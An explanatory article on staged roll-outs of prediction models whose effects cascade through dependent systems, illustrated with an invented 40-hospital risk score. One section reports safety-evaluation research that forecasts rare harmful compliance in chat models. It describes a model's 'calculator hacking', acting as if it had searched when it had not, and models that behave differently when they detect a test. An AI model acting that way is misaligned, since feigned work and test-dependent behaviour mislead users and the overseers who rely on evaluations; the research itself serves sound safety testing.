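# Staged roll-outs for models whose effects cascade: what testing misses and how to design the trial

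## What a staged roll-out is, and when a model's effects cascade

A staged roll-out puts a new model into real use in stages of increasing exposure, with a decision before each new stage about whether to move on. A model here is a program that turns inputs into a prediction, a score or a text, usually after training on past data. Exposure is the share or number of real cases in which a person or another system acts on the new model's output. Each stage has a set exposure, a minimum length and conditions for moving on. Software companies release new versions this way, and hospitals and governments use similar methods under other names.

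The main argument for a staged roll-out is that a defect does less damage before engineers find it. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for engineers who run large online services, gives the example of a release whose defect makes 20% of requests fail. If engineers send the release to everyone at once, 20% of all requests fail. If they send it to 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%), and they find the same defect. This calculation holds only if the damage stays with the requests that reached the new version. Google warns that a bad new version can harm the old one running beside it if the two can fail together. The condition is much less likely to hold when other systems and other people's decisions draw on the model, because a change that reaches 5% of cases can then alter what happens to the other 95%.

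### From offline test to full use

A team starts with pre-deployment tests, which are any evaluations it makes before anyone acts on the model's output in real use. Most are offline, meaning the team runs the model on stored cases with known outcomes and counts the errors. Next, the team does a shadow run, in which the new model receives live inputs and the team records its output, but nobody acts on it, so this is still a pre-deployment test. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery*, a review of systems in real clinics, divides its evidence the same way, into studies on historical data, "silent" deployments that do not influence clinicians, and systems that have become part of care.

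After that, somebody acts on the output. In a pilot, a small, chosen group uses it, such as one ward or one town. In a canary, engineers send a small share of live traffic to the new version and compare it with the old one. The two also differ in how long they take. According to *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site, a canary should finish in minutes or hours, whereas a test meant to show a statistically significant difference in business results can take days. A hospital running a canary should allow more time than a website would, because a patient's recovery takes longer to observe than a failed web request.

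Wider stages follow, and then full use. During the roll-out, the team may keep some cases on the old model as a holdback group for comparison. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives much the same sequence, explaining that offline evaluation cannot fully predict how a model behaves once it is live. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that matched specialists on stored data but failed in Thailand because of poor lighting and slow internet.

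Between any two stages, the team can roll back, which means returning cases from the new model to the previous one. Alenezi points out that a model may rely on particular data definitions and transformations, so the team has to restore the whole configuration. A roll-back also helps only future cases and can't undo an act such as cutting the wrong duct in surgery. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, on software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, therefore asks for stronger evidence the closer the output comes to an irreversible act, starting with tests on outside data, then silent deployment, then small live studies, and finally comparative trials.

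### Where the practice comes from

The idea of phases comes from medicine. A new drug normally goes first to a few people, to check safety and dose, then to larger groups to see whether it works, and then into a comparison with existing treatment. After approval, doctors continue to report harms. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework for medical AI modelled on these phases and noted where software differs from drugs and devices. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists several similar schemes from 2019 to 2022, which have between four and seven phases.

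Software engineering supplied the canary, named after the birds that miners took underground because gas overcame a bird before it overcame a man. Google defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. Engineers added speed to the medical idea, and often automatic reversal: if the new version's error rate strays too far from the old one's, the system pauses and rolls back. (Developers of general-purpose AI models have a staged practice of their own, with different problems.)

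Both traditions work best when treating some cases doesn't affect the untreated ones. This is roughly true of most drugs, since one patient's blood-pressure tablet does nothing to the patient in the next bed, though vaccines and antibiotics are long-known exceptions. When a model feeds other systems, this assumption needs checking every time.

### Dependents and cascades

A dependent is any system, person or decision that uses the model's output, directly or through another system. A cascade occurs when a change in the model's output alters one dependent, which then alters others.

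Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word more broadly, for all the ways the parts of an AI system affect one another through their inputs and outputs. Their hypothetical example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service reads the combined text and predicts a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply around that plan. The employee's moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, though no single part need have malfunctioned. Neumann and Singh do not measure how often such things happen. They argue that auditors mostly examine the underlying model alone or the finished application as a black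 box, and so overlook the interactions between the parts.

An update to a model does not always cascade, even when other work depends on that model. *Work Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do office work, contrasts two updates to a reporting process. A new forecasting method may change a budget estimate that another team already uses, while an extra check of the sources may leave the estimate unchanged.

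A cascade can also occur when the new model is no worse than the old one. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) examines swapping one learned module in a system built from several. Gains in some combinations and losses in others were of similar size, so the average change was near zero even though individual downstream decisions flipped. Something similar can happen when the new model is better. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) compares versions 3 and 4 of SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission for almost everyone in Scotland. The usual measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.781 to 0.799, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. Yet the 50,000 people whom version 4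 placed at highest risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's top 50,000 did, so at least that many names on the list had changed. This improvement is also a large change for any service that works from the top of the list.

### Three routes by which effects spread

Effects can cascade **through data** when one system's output is another system's input. In the budget estimate example from *Work Agents*, the forecasting team changes its method, and a colleague finds that her department can no longer afford two posts. She may never learn why. The receiving system may also have settings that suited the old output. If a program raises an alarm whenever a score passes 0.7, and the new model gives the same people slightly higher scores, the program will raise more alarms even though nobody has changed it. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026),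 a framework that draws on the experience of Swedish companies and public agencies, notes that such flows can also be circular, with one model's inferences serving as data for other models.

**Through people and shared resources.** A model can affect other cases because they share a limited supply of staff time, beds, money or road space, even if no data passes between them. A navigation app that starts sending drivers down a side street delays the residents, including those who have never installed it. This is spillover, an effect of the new model on cases that did not receive it; statisticians call it interference. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* models a hospital that picks the patients at highest risk of readmission for extra help, up to the number that its staff can see in a day. Under that limit, if a new score moves one patient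 into the group, another drops out. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports a pattern that could also come from shared resources. Pooled studies of AI early-warning systems suggest that total hospital stays may shorten while intensive-care stays lengthen, possibly because staff spot deterioration sooner and admit more patients to intensive care. If this tentative explanation is right, a system that benefits one ward may also leave fewer intensive-care beds for other patients.

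A model's effects can cascade **through future data**. In this kind of feedback, people act on a prediction, their action changes the outcome, and the changed outcome enters the records from which later models learn. Suppose a shop's forecasting program predicts weak demand for umbrellas. The manager orders ten and sells them all, so next year's program estimates demand at ten from the sales records, even if more customers wanted umbrellas. A weather forecast, by contrast, does not change the rain. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) take this contrast from the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

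Balcarcel and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases in which the loop runs in opposite directions. In one, a model estimates a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and doctors withhold an artificial-lung treatment from anyone below 10%. The patients die, the hospital retrains the model on those deaths, and the estimate falls to 0%. In the other, a model correctly warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and doctors treat the patient in time to prevent it, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. The model therefore appears less accurate when doctors respond well to its warnings.

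The second kind of loop is a concern for SPARRA because general practitioners could already see version 3's scores during the years that supplied version 4's training data. If a risk factor produced a high score and the doctor stepped in, an admission may not have happened, and the factor then looks harmless in the records. Liley and colleagues warn that simply replacing version 3 with version 4 could underestimate those patients' risk and draw care away from them. They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would make predictions slightly less accurate. They infer the problem from the structure of the data and do not report observed harm. OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023) summarises simulations that point to the same problem, based on 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American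 institutions. The simulations covered retraining a model after use, building a new one after an old one had been in use, and running two at once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that such models may impair both themselves and each other. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, one of the researchers spoke of a "model-eat-model world", which is a stronger claim than a simulation can support, though the mechanism is sound. The mechanism is also slow, because the lag (the time between a model's output and when its effect can be observed) may be a year or more.

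### An invented example: forty hospitals and one risk score

The following case and its numbers are invented. A group of 40 hospitals admits 50 patients a day at each site, 2,000 in all. The group uses a score to predict which patients will deteriorate, and wants to replace it with a new model. Using the new model at one hospital would therefore expose 2.5% of patients to it. The current score has six dependents.

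| Dependent (invented example) | What it does with the score | Main route of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ward alerts | Call a nurse to the bedside above a set value | People and shared resources |
| Intensive-care bed allocation | Ranks patients who are waiting for a bed | People and shared resources |
| Nurse staffing | Sets numbers for coming shifts from the predicted risk on each ward | People and shared resources |
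| Transfers between hospitals | Helps to decide who moves, and where | People and shared resources |
| Sepsis model | Takes the score as one of its own inputs | Data |
| Training records | Store scores, treatments and outcomes for next year's models | Future data |

Suppose the new score flags one more patient in every fifty than the old one did, and a hospital that pilots it gets one extra alert a day. A nurse answers the alert while her other patients wait. The doctor moves the flagged patient into the last intensive-care bed. Someone in the emergency department then needs that bed and goes by ambulance to a second hospital, which still uses the old score and now has one bed fewer for its other patients. The flagged patient recovers, so the records show a high score followed by no deterioration. Meanwhile, the sepsis model, which was tuned on the old score, has been receiving slightly higher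 values all day. Any of these effects might be for the best, and the early bed may have saved a life. But a comparison of the two hospitals would attribute the recovery to the new score and the overcrowding to the old one.

*Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, a review of computer models of patients, wards, hospitals and regions, notes that predictions at one level may influence decisions at another, and that it is still unclear how uncertainty accumulates between levels.

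### A trial or a slow launch

The results of a trial can change a decision, whereas in a slow launch the organisation has already made the decision and the stages only set the pace. Both can follow the same calendar, such as one hospital in March, five in May and forty by December.

Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, reviewed British policy pilots for the Cabinet Office and wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of a policy that is "still open to adjustment in the light of the evidence compiled". Where ministers had already fixed both the policy and its delivery, he called a pilot redundant and advised against running one. According to a later summary by PIRU, a policy-research unit, the review found that officials often did not evaluate so-called pilots at all, or made their decisions before the evaluators reported. Jowell also objected to labels such as "trailblazer"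 and "pathfinder", which imply that a policy works before anyone has tested it.

The line between a pilot and a slow launch is not always sharp. In several schemes that Jowell describes, the commitment was more or less fixed, but a pilot could still improve the details. So it helps to ask which decision is still open: whether to adopt the model, where, or in what form. A slow launch is also useful because it spreads training and installation over months and gives staff time to adjust.

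In the invented hospital group, the roll-out is a trial if the old score still runs, someone has written down in advance what result would halt or reverse the change (a stop rule), and a named person has the authority to act on that rule. If the group has already cancelled the old score's contract and given all 40 hospitals their starting dates, the roll-out is a slow launch, and a bad month at the first hospital will not delay the second.

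## What testing before release can and cannot show

The group can test the new score on any number of stored cases before any of the 40 hospitals acts on it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, as Alenezi does, that such tests identify certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate real use. They want audits to continue after release, and they borrow their categories from a NIST report on monitoring. Their claim about testing is too general to plan a trial with, though few people who run models would disagree with it. At least three separate arguments support it, and some are stronger than others.

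One argument is about combinations: the dependents can be in more joint states than anyone can try. Another is about rarity, since a harm that strikes one patient in 50,000 will probably not turn up among 10,000 test cases. The third is about feedback, because some effects come into being only when people act on the model's output. (A team also can't test a dependent that it doesn't know it has.)

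### Too many combinations

Suppose each of the six dependents in the invented hospital group can run in three modes: normally, under overload, or on a fallback that ignores the score. The group then has 3⁶ = 729 possible joint states, and a seventh dependent would raise the number to 2,187. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. The device has 10²⁰ possible input combinations, while most budgets pay for a few hundred tests.

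Kuhn, at the American standards institute NIST, and his co-authors at NASA asked how many of a program's inputs a typical failure involves. If a microwave oven fails whenever the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the failure has two conditions, and any test that includes both will expose it, whatever the other settings. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives another example, a device that failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

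The 2004 paper compiles failure reports from several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to show how many conditions it took to trigger the flaw. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It exposed over 80% of some kinds of fault but only about half of those in the software's engine and interface, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to test the connections between systems.

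A few tests cover every pair because each test covers many pairs at once. Three dependents with two modes each have eight joint states, but the four tests below include every combination of modes for any two dependents.

| Test (invented example) | Ward alerts | Intensive-care bed allocation | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Normal | Overloaded | Overloaded |
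| 3 | Overloaded | Normal | Overloaded |
| 4 | Overloaded | Overloaded | Normal |

The saving grows with the number of dependents. Six dependents form 15 pairs, each with nine combinations of modes, which makes 135 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, so nine tests would be enough if no combination were repeated. Test designers can rarely avoid all repeats, and Kuhn and colleagues suggest multiplying this minimum by as much as two or three, which gives 18 to 27 tests instead of 729. By the same reasoning, covering every set of four dependents would take at least 81 tests, and perhaps 160 to 240.

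The number of combinations is a weak reason to leave effects untested here. If the group builds a copy of its systems in which software can set each mode, and each run takes a minute, even all 729 runs will finish in about 12 hours. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* does not guarantee that this approach will find every defect, but it cites studies in which testing combinations of four to six factors was enough to find every fault that exhaustive testing found.

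The argument regains some strength when the dependents include people, because no manager will overload a real intensive-care unit to complete a set of tests. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as a cascade does. An alert that arrives before someone takes the last bed has different consequences from the same alert an hour later, and six events can happen in 720 different orders. Their evidence also comes from conventional programs, where a fault often lies in one identifiable condition in the code. A trained model may go wrong through small contributions from dozens of a patient's measurements, so a team shouldn't assume that two or three of them are enough to trigger the error.

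Some notorious failures required only a single input value, not a combination. Kuhn and colleagues cite the USS Yorktown, a warship on which someone entered a zero in one database field. A program divided by the zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the whole ship. One simple test in harbour could have triggered this cascade, but presumably nobody had thought to try a zero.

### Harms too rare to turn up

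Suppose the group runs the new score on 10,000 stored patients and finds no harmful error. The true error rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how far above. Let p be the chance of a harmful error in one case. If the cases are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

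(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in 10,000 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The invented group admits 2,000 patients a day, or 730,000 a year, so this result is compatible with about 219 harmed patients a year (730,000 × 0.0003). The true number may well be zero, but the group can't know that from this test. To lower the bound to one patient a year, it would need 2.19 million cases without a failure, which is three years of admissions.

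Even this calculation depends on generous assumptions. The patients in the stored records have to resemble future ones, and the cases have to be independent, so 10,000 readings from 500 patients do not count as 10,000 cases. Whoever checks the results also has to recognise a harmful error, which is difficult when effects cascade because the harm may fall on someone other than the patient being checked. If a nurse answers a needless alert while the patient in the next bed deteriorates, the flagged patient's record will not show that harm.

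*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that developers can learn about rare events without running a larger test. Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of questions, but users send them billions a day. These models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. A test that records only "refused" or "complied" therefore loses information. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Among questions that never produced a failure in testing, some were much more likely to produce one than others.

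They then studied how the worst questions get worse as the number of questions grows. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, they found a nearly straight-line relation:

log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of questions that score above ψ, and a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. In effect, they measured how much worse the worst question in 1,000 is than the worst in 100, and used that trend to predict the worst in 100,000.

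Researchers tested this kind of forecasting on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, this happened 72% of the time. The method understated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

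This is a good reply to the rarity argument, within limits. If the hospital group could forecast harm to within a factor of ten, an estimate of 20 patients might still mean 2 or 200. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users change what they ask. The method also needs graded evidence of near misses. A language model's varying answers provide this, but a risk score normally gives the same patient the same number every time, so the group would need a substitute, such as how close a patient with a wrong score came to missing an alert.

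### Effects that predictions create

More test cases and better extrapolation help little when the outcome depends on the prediction itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In the paper's example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A prediction can also defeat itself. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), so many drivers follow the advice on the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

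In ordinary machine learning, a team looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use. D(old) is the distribution of cases that arise while people act on the old model's output, and D(new) is the distribution when they act on the new model's output. The stored records come from D(old), so an offline test measures the new model's error on D(old). The team wants to know its error on D(new), which nobody can sample until people act on the new model's output.

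In an invented example, 1,000 patients in the hospital group each have a 20% risk of dying. Without a warning, 200 of them would die. The new score estimates their risk correctly and flags every patient above 15%, so staff treat all 1,000. Treatment halves their mortality to 10%, and 100 die. The group then retrains the model on that year's records, in which 10% of such patients died. The next year, the retrained model estimates a 10% risk for 1,000 similar patients and flags none of them. Mortality returns to 20%, and 200 die.

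The retrained version would pass any test of accuracy on the stored records, because it predicts a 10% risk of death for such patients and 10% of them died. The records don't include the 100 extra deaths, which will happen only if the group adopts the retrained version.

In this case no fixed estimate of the patients' mortality can be right. If the estimate is above 15%, they are treated and 10% die, but if it is 15% or less, they are not treated and 20% die. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that its own use produces. No estimate for these patients is stable in this sense, and a group that retrained its model every year would flag them for treatment in alternate years.

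*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes accuracy as paradoxical when predictions can change outcomes. Checking the predictions again after release doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor that shapes outcomes can be calibrated, meaning its predicted rates match the observed ones, and still have the highest possible expected loss in use. A doctor who withholds treatment because of a bleak forecast will often see the forecast come true. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe this danger in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

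The strength of the feedback depends on how often staff act on the score. In the invented case, if they treat a share a of the flagged patients, mortality among those patients is 20% − (10% × a). When staff act on 40% of the flags, mortality is 16% and the retrained model still flags these patients, but when they act on 60%, mortality is 14% and the flags stop. A group can therefore lose the warning because its staff follow the score closely. Stored records cannot show what a will be for a score that nobody has used yet.

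A team can assume values for unknown quantities and simulate the results. Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai and colleagues did this in 2023, in the simulation behind the phrase "model-eat-model world". The simulation used 130,000 admissions to Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting*. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The researchers assumed that clinicians followed some share of the warnings and that treatment prevented some share of the bad outcomes, then varied both shares and measured how the models' performance changed.

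For the first two scenarios they set the models to catch 90% of the patients who would die, and measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. A loss of specificity at that setting means more false alarms for the same number of deaths caught. ACP Internist gives the losses:

| Scenario in the simulation | Loss |
|---|---|
| Use a mortality model, then retrain it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
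| Use a kidney-injury model, then build a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Use both models at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The second row matters most to a group with several models, because the damage spreads from one model to another. Kidney injury can lead to death, so staff who prevent it also prevent some deaths, which changes the records the mortality model learns from.

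These losses come from a simulation, and no hospital has observed them. Their size depends on assumptions about how often clinicians comply and how well treatment works, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. It is good evidence that the mechanism can do serious damage under some assumptions, but a poor guide to how much damage to expect in a particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each site, and hospitals to record when a prediction influenced care. In the invented group, such a record would let the developers distinguish patients who were never in danger from those saved by a warning.

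### Replayed traffic and simulated users

Developers have worked hard to make tests more lifelike, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are good enough to change what a team should expect from testing. One method is to replay recorded traffic through the new model, which works very well for finding plain technical failures. *FIRE* (2026) describes a very large recommendation service that replays billions of recorded requests a day on isolated machines, using less than 1% of the corresponding serving capacity. Over 90 days, more than 200,000 processes on those machines ended abnormally without directly affecting any process that served users. Some replay tests also let the new version call real downstream systems, so engineers can see how those systems respond. This makes the test more realistic, but the test can then do harm, so engineers have to contain it.

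Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay to forecast how often OpenAI's chat models would behave in unwanted ways after release. They took past conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counted unwanted behaviours in the replies, such as producing disallowed content or deceiving the user. They compared the resulting forecasts with the rates after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

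The method was good at predicting the direction of change. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour's rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. These figures cover only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the live one. They estimate that with a perfect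 copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Replay also helps with the separate problem that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A detector classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

Replaying past conversations does much less to capture feedback, because Williams and colleagues regenerate a single reply and the user never reacts to it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is also unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Models that use tools are even harder to test, because a model that edits files or sends requests changes the environment for its next step. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. In a separate study of coding work, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools'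 responses. When they gave it the original conversation, the matching code and examples of past responses, a judge model misclassified the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. Engineers can apparently copy the state of a computer system quite well, at least when they have the full code.

People's habits are harder to copy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that replay preserves historical selection. A log contains only the work that people submitted and the system accepted, and a new model can change what they submit. In the hospital group, doctors who come to trust the new score may order the blood tests it uses for more of their patients. Last year's records don't include those extra results, so replaying them cannot show the effect of this change.

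Simulated users can at least respond to the model being tested. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in Brazil. A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent, while the simulator generates a made-up result for each tool call. The team screened 29 configurations of freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tried the chosen model on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

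That is a useful result, though two of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator. The team used simulation to choose candidates for a live experiment, which seems to be its strongest use. But live tests of the approved candidates can't show how many good ones the simulation rejected. And because the simulator generates the tool results instead of calling the bank's systems, a test can show that the agent requested a change of address but not whether those systems would have made it, which is a large omission for a model with many dependents.

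Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Real customers wrote short messages, left out details and complained. About 15% of their messages were polite, compared with 49% of those from one widely used model. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulators were also least accurate at imitating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a team that relies on them will tend to miss failures that affect those groups.

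The same difficulty would be greater with a simulated nurse. Somebody would have to decide how many needless alerts she answers before she starts to ignore them, and that number is one of the main things the group needs a trial to find out.

### Which effects exist before anyone acts

One way to sort the effects is to ask whether a team with unlimited money and a perfect copy of today's systems, records and staff habits could find them. If it could, the effects already exist, and testing misses them only because finding them costs too much. The team could not find effects that depend on how people will change their habits in response to the new output, because the copy doesn't contain them. The effects for the invented hospital group are sorted this way below.

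| Effect (invented example) | What tests can show before release |
|---|---|
| The new score sends more alerts | Nearly everything: count the stored patients whose new score passes the alert value |
| The sepsis model receives higher values | Nearly everything: run it on stored patients with the new scores |
| Alerts fail when bed allocation is on its fallback | Whether it happens, in a test copy: 18 to 27 runs cover this and every other pair |
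| One patient in 50,000 gets a dangerously wrong score | An upper bound, at a price: about 150,000 clean cases to rule out a rate that high |
| A flagged patient takes the last bed and an ambulance goes elsewhere | The likely size, if the group assumes how often doctors act on a flag |
| Next year's model underestimates the patients whom staff treated | That it can happen, but its size only under an assumed response |
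| Nurses begin to ignore alerts | Very little beyond a guess from similar systems |

Finding faults that involve combinations or rare cases therefore depends mostly on how much the group spends on testing, and it should spend its test budget on them before the first hospital goes live. If a pilot reveals that the sepsis model can't cope with the new values, the group has exposed patients to a fault it could have found by testing on a data file. The group should simulate the bed and retraining effects under several assumed responses. If the result is harmless under all of them, the group can worry less, and if it is disastrous under one, the group knows what to measure. Only real use will show the actual response, and some responses may appear only at high exposure.

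## Finding everything that depends on the model

Before the hospital group can test or measure any of these effects, it needs a list of the people and programs that use the score. Its first list will probably be too short, because a score can be used without the knowledge of the team that runs it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google called such users undeclared consumers. For example, if a team saves its model's predictions in a file or log that others can read, an engineer elsewhere may build a system that uses them. When the first team later improves its model, it also changes that system's inputs, without knowing that the system exists.

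The same paper repeats the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which Sculley and colleagues had already stated in *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014). They first apply it within a single model, which weighs its inputs against one another, so if the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may shift too. In the invented group, the sepsis model takes the risk score as an input alongside temperature and blood pressure. A new risk score may therefore change how much the sepsis model should rely on temperature, even if the temperature readings stay the same. Taken literally, the principle is too strong, since some updates leave a dependent system's work unchanged. For mapping, though, it is sensible to assume that every connected system will change until somebody has checked.

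Sculley and colleagues also describe how improving a model can do harm. Suppose the old score overstates the risk of patients over 80 by five percentage points, and the developers of the sepsis model subtract five points to compensate. The new score is accurate for these patients, but the sepsis model still subtracts five points and so uses a risk that is too low. A map should therefore record what each dependent does with the score as well as who uses it.

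### Four ways to find dependents

The easiest place to start is the access log of the server that produces the score. Programs usually request a score through an API, a fixed way for one program to request data from another, and identify themselves with an API key, which works like a password. Counting requests by key shows which programs fetch the score directly and how often. A short log can miss programs that rarely fetch the score. A job that runs once a quarter has about a one-in-three chance (30 ÷ 91) of appearing in a 30-day log. The log also doesn't distinguish between programs that share a key, or show those that read a copy of the score. If the group's data warehouse fetches the score once and 14 reports read the warehouse's copy, the log lists only the warehouse.

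Engineers then use data lineage, a record of where each column of data came from and which programs copied it onward. They start at the score's column and follow it through every table, report and model, which is how they would find those 14 reports. The record stops wherever the data leaves the systems that the lineage software can read, for example in an emailed spreadsheet, a printed list or a telephone call.

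Interviews can find the people at the end of that trail. Questions about a decision work better than questions about the software. A transfer coordinator who says she doesn't use the risk score may still look for a red square beside the patient's name, and the square's colour may depend on the score. Asking "What do you check before you agree to a transfer?" will reveal this. Interviewers also need to ask what she would do if the red square disappeared, because her answer shows how much depends on it. But interviews reach only the people somebody thought to ask, and those people may describe the official procedure and leave out their own shortcuts.

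Comparing two methods gives a rough idea of how many dependents both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose logs and lineage together find five dependents in the invented group: ward alerts, intensive-care bed allocation, nurse staffing, the sepsis model and the training records. Interviews find four: the alerts, the beds, the staffing and the transfers between hospitals. Logs and lineage had already found three of those four, so they probably find about three-quarters of all dependents. If five is three-quarters of the total, the total is about 6.7. The two methods together have found six, so there may be one more. This is only a hint, because the numbers are so small. The estimate will also be too low if both methods miss the same users. For example, both would probably miss a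 night-shift doctor with a private spreadsheet.

A short, announced interruption can reveal such users. The team announces that the score will be unavailable for half an hour, gives a phone number and sees who calls. Some people may call as soon as they read the notice. Google's engineers describe using deliberate outages for a related purpose in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Chubby, a service that other Google systems use to coordinate their work, failed so rarely that teams built systems that assumed it never would. In quarters without enough real failures, the engineers took it down on purpose, which exposed unwise dependencies soon after teams had added them.

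A hospital needs to take more care than that. It can interrupt the score at one site on a weekday morning, with senior staff on the wards and a manual method of assessing patients ready. It can also cut off one route at a time, such as the shared file or a single API key. The screen should read "score unavailable", because staff may take a blank as good news. The greater danger is a program that treats a missing score as zero, because every patient then appears safe and nobody telephones. Before the interruption, engineers should try the missing value on a test copy of every program they know about. Even then, the interruption won't reveal anyone who didn't need the score in that half-hour.

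### Why the map goes out of date

Neumann and Singh, whose workplace chatbot example appeared earlier, look at cascades from two viewpoints. In what they call a component cascade, effects build up as each part of the system passes its output to the next. Parts can add information, change how a model processes it, adapt it to a particular user, block some of it or change its format. Even a change of format can matter, as when a ward screen that turns scores into red or amber hides a rise from 40% to 60% because red starts at 70%.

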